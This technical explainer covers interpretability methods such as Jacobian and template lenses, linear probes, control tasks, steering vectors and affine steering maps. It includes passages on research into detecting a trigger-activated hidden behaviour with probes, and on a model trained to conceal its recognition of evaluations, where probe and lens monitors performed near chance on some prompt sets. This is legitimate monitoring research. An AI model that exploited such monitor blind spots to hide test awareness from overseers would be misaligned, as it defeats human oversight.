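In Sonnet 4.5, J-space has meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues call these the workspace layers, after the global workspace theory of consciousness, and base the boundaries on several statistics. At about 38%, the readouts become sharply peaked on a few tokens, the same top token begins to persist across neighbouring positions, and the lens vectors spread out to fill most of the residual stream. At about 92%, the top tokens suddenly start to match the model's next-token prediction. The similarities among lens vectors also divide the layers into three blocks, although sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

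All of these statistics depend on the lens, so they can't show whether it simply fails in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues ran a test that doesn't depend on the lens. They replaced the input vector of a country name with a mixture of two countries' vectors, varied the proportions, and measured where each layer's activation fell on the line between the two unmixed cases. In early layers, the activation moved gradually as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed near one end and then jumped to the other. The boundary therefore corresponds to a real change in how the model processes its input, but earlier layers may still hold content that the lens cannot read.

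### Decodable information and used information

Lens readouts, like trained classifiers, can detect a concept that has no effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read passages that never named the language they were written in. The model had to name the language, answer a question about it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the language changed partway through. The language's name appeared in the lens readouts at similar rates in all four tasks. But swapping *Spanish* for *French* in lens coordinates changed the answers only when the model had to name the language or answer a question about it. The model needs information about the language to continue a Spanish passage in Spanish, so it presumably used another representation of the language for that task.

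A concept that is missing from a readout may still be represented and in use. For example, when the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at roughly the right column, but number tokens were almost completely absent from the readouts. They appeared when the model was asked how many characters a line had.

This problem affects the Jacobian lens even though its vectors come from derivatives and so describe causal effects. Those effects are averages over many contexts, so a high score means that the activation points in a direction that usually promotes a word. Later layers may respond differently in a particular case. Mazaheri found that replacing three different components of one layer shifted the readout by nearly the same amount, to within 12%, while the effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

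Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property of interest. For example, a probe for part of speech may detect word frequency instead. They recommend using probes to detect information and generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test with edits.

### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where W and b come from training on labelled activations. For classification, g is usually the softmax function. A flexible enough probe can do well by memorising its training examples, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the activation.

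A control task measures how well a probe can learn random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word type a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by learning which label each word type was given. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which differs from the selectivity of an edit. For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but had higher selectivity.

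*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best a probe can do is memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar words. A probe that is bad at memorising can therefore have high selectivity without being especially good at the real task.

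Later work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a particular hidden state from a chain of thought would succeed. Patching in states from earlier positions succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The paper scored probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes had therefore learned more than position, although these controls don't rule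 out other correlates of success.

### Testing readouts against a known label

Probes are attractive for monitoring because they can detect a behaviour without explaining its mechanism. In a 2024 study described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt activates. They took the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Projecting new activations onto this direction identified the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

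A more recent study was much less encouraging. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether readouts can reveal that a model recognises a prompt as a test when its reasoning doesn't mention this. Such recognition normally has no reliable label, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, but to leave both the symbol and the recognition out of its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from activations at earlier positions, using ten linear probes and 22 readouts based on the Jacobian lens. The lens readouts added up the probability of words related to evaluation, and some subtracted the probability of words related to deployment or of control words. All the methods came from the model before this training, so none used any information about what the symbol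 meant.

The table gives the AUC of the best probe and the best lens readout at the position just before the model starts reasoning, where both performed best.

| Prompts | Best probe | Best lens readout |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 |

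On Triggers, neither method was distinguishable from chance. The BBH scores are hard to interpret because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Donnelly and colleagues also chose the best methods and position after seeing the results, so anyone who has to choose in advance should expect lower scores.

The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared mostly with exam-like formats and was rare on tasks with tool use even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The readouts may therefore have failed partly because the symbol doesn't match the concept they target. Still, a readout that works for one hidden behaviour won't necessarily work for another.

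### One hidden variable under five instructions

Mazaheri's benchmark distinguishes whether a variable is decodable from whether it is visible in the Jacobian lens. Each prompt for Qwen3.6-27B contains a table that pairs four languages with symbols, such as Japanese with K, followed by a passage in one of those languages. Only the final instruction differs.

| Condition | Instruction | Role of the passage's language |
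|---|---|---|
| Automatic | continue the passage | needed, but never named |
| Report | name the passage's language | the answer itself |
| Flexible | give the symbol for the passage's language | an unstated intermediate step |
| Control | say whether the passage contains a question mark | not needed |
| Supplied | treat the language as Swedish and give its symbol | replaced by a stated language |

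Mazaheri trained a single probe matrix on the first four conditions together and tested it on new passages. The probe identified the correct language out of 20 with accuracy 0.575 in the control condition and up to 0.808 in the report condition. A probe trained on shuffled labels, with its layer chosen in the same way, reached 0.090. The language could therefore be decoded even when the model didn't need it.

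However, a probe trained on one condition alone didn't transfer well. A probe trained on control had an accuracy of 0.163 on report, which rose to 0.613 after subtracting each condition's average activation. Activations in the two conditions seem to encode the language along similar directions but occupy different regions of activation space. A probe can therefore fail on a new type of prompt even when the activations contain the information.

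Lens visibility is the rank of the language's name in the Jacobian-lens readout. Averaged over the workspace layers, the name ranked about 22,000 places higher in the flexible condition than in the control condition, in a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. The model answered 94% of questions correctly in both conditions, although the control question had only two possible answers and the flexible one had four. Visibility was also higher in the flexible condition than in the supplied condition, which used the same table but didn't require the model to infer the language. This second difference held in all four models Mazaheri tested.

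The design has to be strict because small differences between prompts can produce the expected result by themselves. When the table of languages differed between conditions, the difference between flexible and control was 26% larger. The contrast between visibility and decodability is a matter of degree, since the probe's accuracy was also higher in the report condition.

### How the measure changes the result

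Mazaheri's main measure was the percentile rank, the fraction of the other tokens that do not score above the target. It can be compared across vocabularies of different sizes, but it hardly separates tokens near the top. Moving from 25th place to first raises it by only 0.0001, while moving from 10,000th to 1,000th raises it by 0.036, even though the first change matters far more to people reading the list from the top.

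In one example, the passage was in Korean and the instruction was to look for a question mark. At layer 45, *Korean* had a percentile rank of 0.9953, but this is weaker evidence that the model was representing the language than it sounds, because more than a thousand tokens ranked higher. The top three were *sentences*, *sentence* and the Chinese word for "sentence".

A logarithmic measure, −log₁₀(1 + the number of tokens ranked higher), gives more weight to changes near the top. A token's move from 25th place to first changes the measure by 1.4, while a move from 10,000th to 1,000th changes it by 1. The difference between the flexible and control conditions peaked at layer 26 when measured by percentile rank. On the logarithmic measure, it peaked at layer 41, at almost three times its layer 26 value.

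The choice of measure can reverse the direction of an effect. The language's name had a higher percentile rank in the supplied condition than in the control condition, but it scored lower in the supplied condition when Mazaheri compared its log-probability with those of other tokens of similar frequency.

Rank also agrees poorly with the sparse decomposition, which defines J-space. At layer 39, Mazaheri decomposed activations into at most 25 lens vectors and compared each language's weight with its percentile rank. The Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings and equals 1 when they match, was 0.24. The weight was zero in 90.9% of activations. One concept ranked third in the readout but was missing from the decomposition, while another was included despite ranking 13,332nd.

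The *insect* example shows how this can happen. A ranked list scores each vector on its full overlap with the activation, whereas a decomposition is meant to count any overlap that several vectors share only once. In the flexible condition of the Korean example, the top tokens at layer 42 were different forms of the same concept in two scripts, and a decomposition may use one of them and give the others no weight. Conversely, a low-ranked vector can fit what remains after the algorithm has accounted for stronger ones. The weights also changed by a factor of 9.1 depending on k. A high rank is therefore not evidence that a concept is part of an activation's J-space component, nor does a weight of zero show that the concept is absent.

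### What a list of tokens leaves out

A concept with no token of its own appears in the readout only as fragments, if at all. Gurnee and colleagues found that *blackmail* appeared as "black" and *photosynthesis* as "phot". "Prompt injection" appeared as two separate words, which the reader has to recognise as a phrase. Some abstract concepts may be spread over so many tokens that none stands out. Additional methods can construct vectors for longer words and phrases.

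A list also doesn't show how its concepts are related. If *spider*, *legs* and *eight* all appear, the reader will probably conclude that the model is computing how many legs a spider has, but the readout contains only the three words. This ambiguity is more serious with two people and two roles, because *Alice*, *Bob*, *doctor* and *patient* could all rank highly without showing who is treating whom.

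Some readouts make no sense, even in the workspace layers. They might be noise from the averaging, concepts that no single token names, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens, so the clear examples in their paper don't show how much of a typical readout a person could interpret.

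## Why a direction that reads a concept may fail to write it

The vectors for reading a concept and steering with it can point in quite different directions, even when the model represents the concept linearly. A reading vector only has to separate activations that contain the concept from those that don't, so adding it to an activation may not produce a change that later layers respond to.

### Filters and patterns

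Suppose that activations fall into two classes, such as prompts with and without some property. Let d be the difference between the two class means, and let S be the covariance matrix of the noise, meaning the variation within each class. If the noise is Gaussian and the same in both classes, the best linear readout is the linear discriminant:

w = S⁻¹d

This vector gives the largest gap between the class means relative to the spread within each class. Take activations with two entries, where

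d = (1, 0) and S = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The concept changes only the mean of the first entry, but the noise in the two entries has a correlation of 0.9. Inverting S gives w proportional to (1, −0.9). Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry cancels most of the noise in the first, so the class means end up 2.29 standard deviations apart, compared with 1 when using the first entry alone.

The cosine between w and d is only 0.74. Suppose a researcher adds just enough of (1, −0.9) to move the readout from one class mean to the other. This takes a multiple of 1/1.81, or 0.55, and shifts the activation by (0.55, −0.50). The readout has then moved the full distance, but the first entry has moved only 55% of the way, and the second entry, which does not carry the concept, has moved by half a unit. A later layer that uses only the first entry will respond about half as much as it would to a full shift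 between the class means, and the edit may disturb whatever depends on the second entry.

This problem is well known in brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls w a filter and distinguishes it from the activation pattern, which describes how the measurements change with the signal. In one example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The filter (1, −1) recovers the signal perfectly, although half its weight is on a channel that contains none of the signal. In another example, the optimal filter is (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

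They also show how to convert a filter into a pattern. For a single readout, the pattern is

a ∝ Cov(h) w

In the two-entry example, multiplying (1, −0.9) by S gives (0.19, 0), which is parallel to d. Using the covariance of all activations instead gives the same direction, because this only adds a multiple of d to the product. The filter and the pattern are parallel only if w is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, as happens when all entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

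In language models, the gap can be much wider than in this example. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the vectors for 150 probes on two models. The pattern and the difference of class means were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the probe's weight vector and the pattern was 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B. At a cosine of 0.30, adding the weight vector moves the activation 3.2 units perpendicular to the pattern for every unit along it. The weights also varied more with the choice of training questions. For these reasons, the paper built its directions from class means.

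### The inner product that links measuring and intervening

A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers, but they behave differently when the coordinates change. If we double the first entry of every activation, we must also double the first entry of a steering vector, but halve the first weight of a probe to keep its readings the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that no conversion from probes to steering vectors works consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Using a probe's weights directly as a steering vector amounts to choosing the ordinary dot product as that inner product.

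Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a different choice for the model's final layer. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. If the rows of W_U for all such pairs differ in the same direction γ, then γ measures the concept, because the dot product of the final activation with γ gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to a positive factor.

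Changing the concept in isolation requires a vector λ that raises the reading on γ without changing the readings of other concepts. Park and colleagues require this only for concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalisation. Suppose gender has the reading vector (1, 0) and capitalisation has (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) raises the gender reading by 1 and the capitalisation reading by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) raises the gender reading by 0.8 and leaves the capitalisation reading unchanged.

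Their causal inner product makes the reading vectors of independent concepts perpendicular, and converts each reading vector into the matching writing vector. They estimate it from the vocabulary:

λ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance of the rows of W_U. The formula assumes that a randomly chosen vocabulary word's values on independent concepts are uncorrelated. Even with this assumption, the theory leaves as many free parameters as the activation has entries, and Park and colleagues fix them by convention.

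They tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For all but one, the differences between paired words were much better aligned than those between random pairs. Adding the writing vector for gender to the final activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five, while the log-odds of "King" over "king" stayed about the same. Most pairs of independent concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but this is weaker evidence because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, found such orthogonality almost everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict it.

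This conversion multiplies by the inverse covariance of the vocabulary vectors, whereas the one for patterns multiplies by the covariance of the activations. They generally give different results because they serve different purposes. A pattern describes how activations vary with a readout, including any correlated concepts. The causal inner product is meant to exclude independent concepts, even if they usually occur together in text. Park and colleagues did not extend it to intermediate layers, where most edits take place.

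### What a lens vector maximises

Jacobian-lens vectors come from the model's response to changes, so they avoid one weakness of probes. Let u be a token's row of W_U, so that its lens vector is v = J_lᵀu. A small change δ to the activation at layer l changes the token's score, averaged over contexts and later positions and before the final normalisation, by

u · (J_l δ) = v · δ

To first order, a change δ of a given length raises the token's score most when it points in the same direction as the lens vector v.

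In the two-entry example, if the later layers used only the first entry, the derivative would be (1, 0), however strongly the noise was correlated. If they subtracted 0.9 times the second entry to cancel noise, the derivative would be (1, −0.9). Adding that vector would be the most efficient small edit, even though the concept normally changes only the first entry. A lens vector is therefore still a filter, but it describes how the model's own later layers read the activation.

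Even if v reads a concept, activations may not naturally move along v when the concept is present. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this using activations for prompts of the form "Tell me about {concept}", minus the average over 100 other concepts. Up to 16 lens vectors together accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance. Swapping this small part of the concept's representation changed the model's reports far more often than swapping the rest.

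The most efficient direction per unit of length also depends on the inner product used to measure length. Ordinary length counts a change of 1 the same in an entry that hardly varies as in one that varies by hundreds. If we instead measure length relative to the natural variation of the activations, the most efficient direction becomes Cov(h) v, which is the activation pattern of the lens readout by the formula of Haufe and colleagues.

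Finally, raising a token's score may not make it more likely than its rivals, because the same edit can raise their scores too. In the earlier example with *spider* = (1, 0, 0) and *ant* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), adding one unit of *spider* raises the *spider* score by 1 and the *ant* score by 0.6, so the gap grows by only 0.4. A step of the same length along *spider* − *ant* widens the gap by 0.89. These calculations are for small changes, so a strong edit may have a different effect.

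### The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses compared

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses as tools for reading, for editing and for predicting the next token.

| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known intermediates | second | last | best on all six prompt sets |
| KL divergence after ablation, two-hop prompts | about half the Jacobian lens's | about half the Jacobian lens's | largest |
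| Answers changed by a swap | fewer | fewer | most, on all three models |
| Predicting the next token | between the other two at most layers | best at every layer | worst |

The reading test measured how often a known intermediate concept, which was neither in the prompt nor the predicted output, appeared among the top k tokens at any layer. Results for a range of k were combined into a score that is 1 if the concept always ranks first. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens modestly on multi-hop questions and word associations, and substantially on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens found almost nothing on associations and poetry. For these sets, the test used activations from just before a full stop or a line break, where a lens that predicts the next token reveals little about the concept.

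The ablation test removes the activation's component along each lens's vector for the intermediate concept and measures the KL divergence. A large divergence can mean that the direction matters or that the edit broke the model. The swap test is more specific because it counts only cases where the model's top answer becomes the one implied by the new concept. On 50 two-hop prompts, Jacobian-lens swaps succeeded 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

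The Jacobian and logit lenses can give different readouts even when their vectors look similar. Between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the average cosine similarity between their vectors for the same token rose from near zero to around 0.7, but their top tokens rarely matched.

Evidence from other models also favours the Jacobian lens for reading, though not always by much. In a readout that Wang and Reid chose as characteristic, a model described a boot striking a sphere without naming the sport. The Jacobian lens gave the sport's name a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned punctuation at around 0.001. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for concepts that the language model Minerva-7B represented but left out of its answers. The Jacobian lens found them in slightly more prompts than the logit lens in each of four depth ranges. Between 61% and 94%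 of the depth, for example, it found them in 25 prompts and the logit lens in 21. The study also used the Jacobian lens to erase false claims that prompts had presupposed, but this made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases. It concludes that the lens is more useful for reading than for intervening.

### Why the best predictor is not the best handle

The tuned lens performs poorly on intermediate concepts largely because of how it is trained. If a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the correct next token is "8", so any probability the lens gives to *spider* increases its training loss, a penalty the Jacobian lens does not have.

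Correlation is another reason. Suppose that one entry of the activation determines the answer, and a second entry usually varies with it but has no effect on later layers. If the first entry is noisy, or if later layers use it nonlinearly, a trained predictor may give weight to the second entry because this improves its predictions. An edit along the predictor's direction would then partly change the second entry, which has no effect. The Jacobian lens gives the second entry no weight because the derivative with respect to it is zero.

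However, prediction and the recovery of intermediates can improve together. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the Jacobian lens from subsets of position pairs and scored prediction by counting how many consecutive layers at the end of the model had the true next token at the top of the readout. Using the 20% of pairs with the most energy improved the recovery of intermediates and raised this count from 0.94 to 1.00. Leaving out the same-position pairs made recovery worse and lowered the count to 0.63. The conflict between prediction and recovery therefore seems to come from training a lens to match the output, rather than from predictive accuracy itself.

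### The template lens

The Jacobian lens has no vector for a word that spans several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues fill this gap with the template lens, which, surprisingly, uses the same formula as a discriminant probe. They took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each, ending just before the word would naturally appear. For each word and layer, they averaged the activations at the final position to get μ_w, then computed

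t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all passages, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. Apart from this constant, t_w has the form S⁻¹d, which seemed a poor choice for writing. What changes the situation is that the label is now the model's own next word.

Let g(h) be the probability that the model continues with w. If h is Gaussian, Stein's lemma states that

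E[∇g(h)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(h)(h − μ)]

The last expectation weights each activation by how likely it is to lead to w, so it equals the overall probability of w times (μ_w − μ). The average gradient is therefore parallel to Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ), which is the template without its stabilising constant. Under these assumptions, the best filter for predicting what the model will output is also the direction that most efficiently makes the model output it. This may not hold for a probe for an external label, such as whether a statement is true, because the model's output may not depend on that label.

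The assumptions hold only roughly, for the same reasons as in the comparison of the Jacobian lens with regression. The template lens also uses the gradient of a probability, whereas the Jacobian lens uses derivatives of the final activation.

Still, the template lens works on concepts that the Jacobian lens misses. It returned *blackmail* where the Jacobian lens had shown only fragments such as "black". When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but swapping the template for *Tchaikovsky* with the one for *Beethoven* changed the answer to "German". Swapping the Jacobian-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not change it. In tests of reading on 126 multi-hop prompts and of swapping on 112 pairs of concepts, the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words, while the template lens performed roughly the same regardless of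 word length.

For single-token concepts, neither lens is clearly better. The template lens was slightly worse at reading and somewhat better at swapping on these prompts, but the order was reversed on the original 50 two-hop prompts. It also shares some of the tuned lens's problems, such as sometimes showing the answer too early. In the final layer, the template lens's top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time. A few words also appeared in many readouts where they made no sense, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. Each new word requires a few hundred runs of the model.

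### A readable variable that gave no control

Replacing a probe's weights with a difference of means solves the filter problem, but the direction still may not change behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after one they have settled. They computed a direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts by subtracting the mean activation for open outcomes from the mean for settled ones at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. This direction also separated the two kinds of prompt in new examples, including some written by a different model.

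They then added the direction, at strengths from −50 to +150, while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero for both choices at every strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at positive strengths, but it also rose by 12 francs at −50, where a direction that controlled the wager should have lowered it. Without steering, wagers were larger when activations lay further along the direction, but this association almost vanished after controlling for prompt features such as topic and amount.

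This null result may mean that the model represents whether an outcome is settled but doesn't use this information to choose a wager. In separate tests on a range of models, changing the status in the prompt itself did not reproduce the human pattern, so even a perfect edit might leave the wagers unchanged. The edit may also have been too weak or in the wrong place. To check this, Walsh and Barkett steered the model while it classified outcomes as settled or open. The share it called settled rose only from 14% to 20% at a strength of +100, and its accuracy stayed near chance. Some of these prompts also contained the instructions twice by mistake. More than a quarter of the steered wagers had no valid match for comparison, partly because the model didn't always answer in the required format.

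Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the effect of steering rose and then fell as strength increased, and varied sharply between layers. They also used differences of means, for concepts such as *Paris*, but measured strength relative to the length of the activation. When they chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, steering worked on all five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the best layer was always about 80% of the way through. Walsh and Barkett steered at a single layer near the middle of their model and did not scale the strengths to the activation's length. Their result is therefore good evidence that this edit does not control the model's wagers, but much weaker evidence that the model never uses the information.

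## Steering: adding a direction to the activations

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) obtained such a vector from a single pair of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Contrastive activation addition averages the difference over many pairs of prompts, and differences between average activations are now the most common steering vectors.

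### The procedure

1. Choose a vector v. The usual choice is the mean activation over prompts that contain the concept minus the mean over prompts that don't. A lens vector needs no example prompts, only a token that names the concept. Probe weights are a third option, though they often write poorly.
2. Choose one or more layers. The vector should come from the same layer, because the direction for a concept can change with depth.
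3. Choose the token positions, such as the last token of the prompt, every token of the user's message, or every token the model generates.
4. Choose a strength α and run the model, replacing h with h + αv at each chosen layer and position.

Strengths from different studies are hard to compare because α multiplies vectors of different lengths. Turner and colleagues typically used values between 3 and 15, while Walsh and Barkett went up to 150. A more informative measure is the length of αv relative to the length of h, or to the change in h when the concept is naturally present. Researchers usually find the layer and strength by trying many combinations, so a fair test needs prompts not used in that search.

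### Spillover onto related concepts

In the three-dimensional example, h = (2.3, 0.4, 5), *spider* is v_s = (1, 0, 0) and *ant* is v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adding *ant* once gives

h + v_t = (2.9, 1.2, 5)

The *ant* reading rises from 1.70 to 2.70, as intended. The *spider* reading also rises, from 2.3 to 2.9. This spillover of 0.6 is the cosine between the two vectors, because

(h + αv_t) · v_s = h · v_s + α(v_t · v_s)

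*Spider* therefore still has the higher reading, and *ant* doesn't overtake it until α exceeds 1.5. A step along the difference, v_t − v_s, closes the gap faster, which is one reason to build steering vectors from differences.

The edit leaves the third entry of h, which stands for everything else, at 5. But it also makes the activation longer, and the next layer normalises the activation before using it. After normalisation, the third entry is 6.5% smaller than it would have been without the edit. At α = 10 it would be 57% smaller, so steering with a large α can weaken unrelated information.

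Spillover also appears in behaviour. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read a story and rate, after each sentence, how strongly it expressed each of six emotions. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. They built a map of the emotions from the model's ratings, and distances between pairs of emotions correlated with the spillover between them (r = 0.65). The correlation was weaker for genres (0.42), and the map did not predict spillover for an arbitrary set of concepts. Steering with differences of means affected other concepts less than steering with probe weights, but its largest effect on the intended concept was also smaller.

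### What a matrix can do that a vector cannot

Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount. An affine map changes an activation h to Wh + b, a shift of (W − I)h + b, where I is the identity matrix, so the shift can depend on h.

| Map | Formula | Shift | Numbers per layer for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | h + αv | the same for every activation | 4,096 |
| Coordinate-wise | ω ⊙ h + b | each entry's shift depends on that entry | 8,192 |
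| Full affine | Wh + b | each entry's shift can depend on all entries | about 16.8 million |

(The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.)

Adding a vector is enough to make the mean activation of one class, such as toxic text, match that of another. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved that adding the difference of means does this with the smallest mean squared change of any affine map. But adding a vector does not change the spread of the activations. Suppose the source activations are single numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The map 2h + 3 matches both the mean and the standard deviation, sending −1 to 1 and 1 to 5. Adding 3 matches only the mean and sends them to 2 and 4.

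For vectors with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances S₁ and S₂, the smallest change that matches both is

W = S₁^(−1/2) (S₁^(1/2) S₂ S₁^(1/2))^(1/2) S₁^(−1/2), b = μ₂ − Wμ₁

If the covariances are equal, W is the identity and the map only adds the difference of means. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) makes the same point using optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving it as little as possible. However, *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) found that individual entries of real activations have different spreads for different behaviours.

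Singh and colleagues tested both maps on GPT-2 large by editing its last hidden state whenever that state was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. Matching the means cut the proportion of toxic completions from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariances as well cut it to 9%. Both maps made the text less fluent, raising its perplexity under a larger model from 24.7 to 28.0 with the first and 30.7 with the second. In a test on dialect bias, the two maps did about equally well.

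A matrix can also make an edit conditional, by reading one direction and writing along another. The vector r = (1, −0.75, 0) has a dot product of 1 with *spider* and 0 with *ant*. For the example activation, r · h = 2, which is exactly the amount of *spider* in h. Now apply the map

h + (r · h)(v_t − v_s)

The result is (1.5, 2, 5), which is 2.5v_t plus the unrelated third entry, so all the *spider* has become *ant*. An activation that contains only *ant* is unchanged, because r gives zero for it. Adding the constant vector 2(v_t − v_s) would have the same effect on h, but it would also turn 2v_t into 4v_t − 2v_s, and no other constant vector can convert *spider* into *ant* while leaving *ant* unchanged.

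Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, derived a map of this kind from data. They looked for the smallest affine change after which activations vary with the source concept's label as they originally varied with the target's. Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of the activation with the two labels, μ the mean activation and S its covariance matrix. For one pair of concepts, their solution simplifies to

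h + (r · (h − μ))(c₂ − c₁), where r = S⁻¹c₁ / (c₁ · S⁻¹c₁)

Since c₁ is parallel to the difference of means for the source concept, r has the same form as the discriminant filter S⁻¹d. The map therefore reads with a filter and writes with a pattern instead of using one vector for both. Estimating S took a sample of 50,000.

They compared this map with a simpler one, h − 2(h · s)s, which reflects the activation along a steering vector s. In the image generator SDXL, both maps turned horses into motorcycles, but the simpler map also turned motorcycles into horses. On motorcycle prompts, it lowered the score for how well images matched "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 52.9, while the new map left it at 70.7. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the new map lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 when steering from toxicity to helpfulness. With the simpler map at the same strength setting, the score was 0.380.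 The simpler map's edit also depends on h, so these results compare two matrices rather than a matrix and a constant vector.

### Maps trained together across layers

Fitting a separate map for each layer creates another problem, because a map at layer 10 changes the activations that reach layer 20. A map fitted to layer 20's unedited activations then receives inputs it was not fitted to. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with LinEAS, which trains the maps for all layers together. The training loss sums the differences between the steered source activations and the unsteered target activations across layers.

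LinEAS uses coordinate-wise maps, so W is diagonal. Such a map can rescale and shift each entry, but it can't read one direction and write along another as the *spider*-to-*ant* map does. Trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced the share of toxic completions by Gemma2-2B from 4.0% to 0.73%. Linear-AcT, an earlier method that fits the same kind of map one layer at a time, reduced it to 1.6%. On DeepSeek-7B, the two methods were about equally effective.

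The advantage of joint training was clearer when Rodríguez and colleagues applied two independently trained maps in succession, such as one for *elephant* and one for *night*. Both concepts appeared in 19% of the sentences generated with the best version of LinEAS, compared with 1.3% for Linear-AcT and 17% when the prompt asked for both concepts instead.

### How later layers change the added vector

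Later layers sometimes seem to cancel an added vector. When Bigelow and colleagues added the weights of a happiness probe at a single early layer, probes detected the change at that layer, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings did not change. When they steered a span of neighbouring layers, the effect reached the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance.

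The effect of a difference-of-means direction did not fade, and adding it at a single layer worked, so the fading depends on the direction as well as the number of layers. Probe weights may point mostly in directions that later layers don't carry forward, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this from later layers actively correcting the change.

Later layers can also change what the added vector represents. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which studies whether models can detect steering, compared vectors for 140 concepts with the changes they caused at layer 41. An affine map fitted to these pairs predicted the change for new concepts with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for a rescaled copy of the original vector. For *anger*, the later layers had largely converted the emotion vector into one that favours "Yes", the answer that reports a detection. Multiplying the original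 vector by the unembedding matrix gave "Yes" a score of −1.7 and "No" a score of about 0. Applying the fitted map first changed these scores to 95.8 and −155.9 and made *anger* itself less prominent.

### Injecting a concept for the model to report

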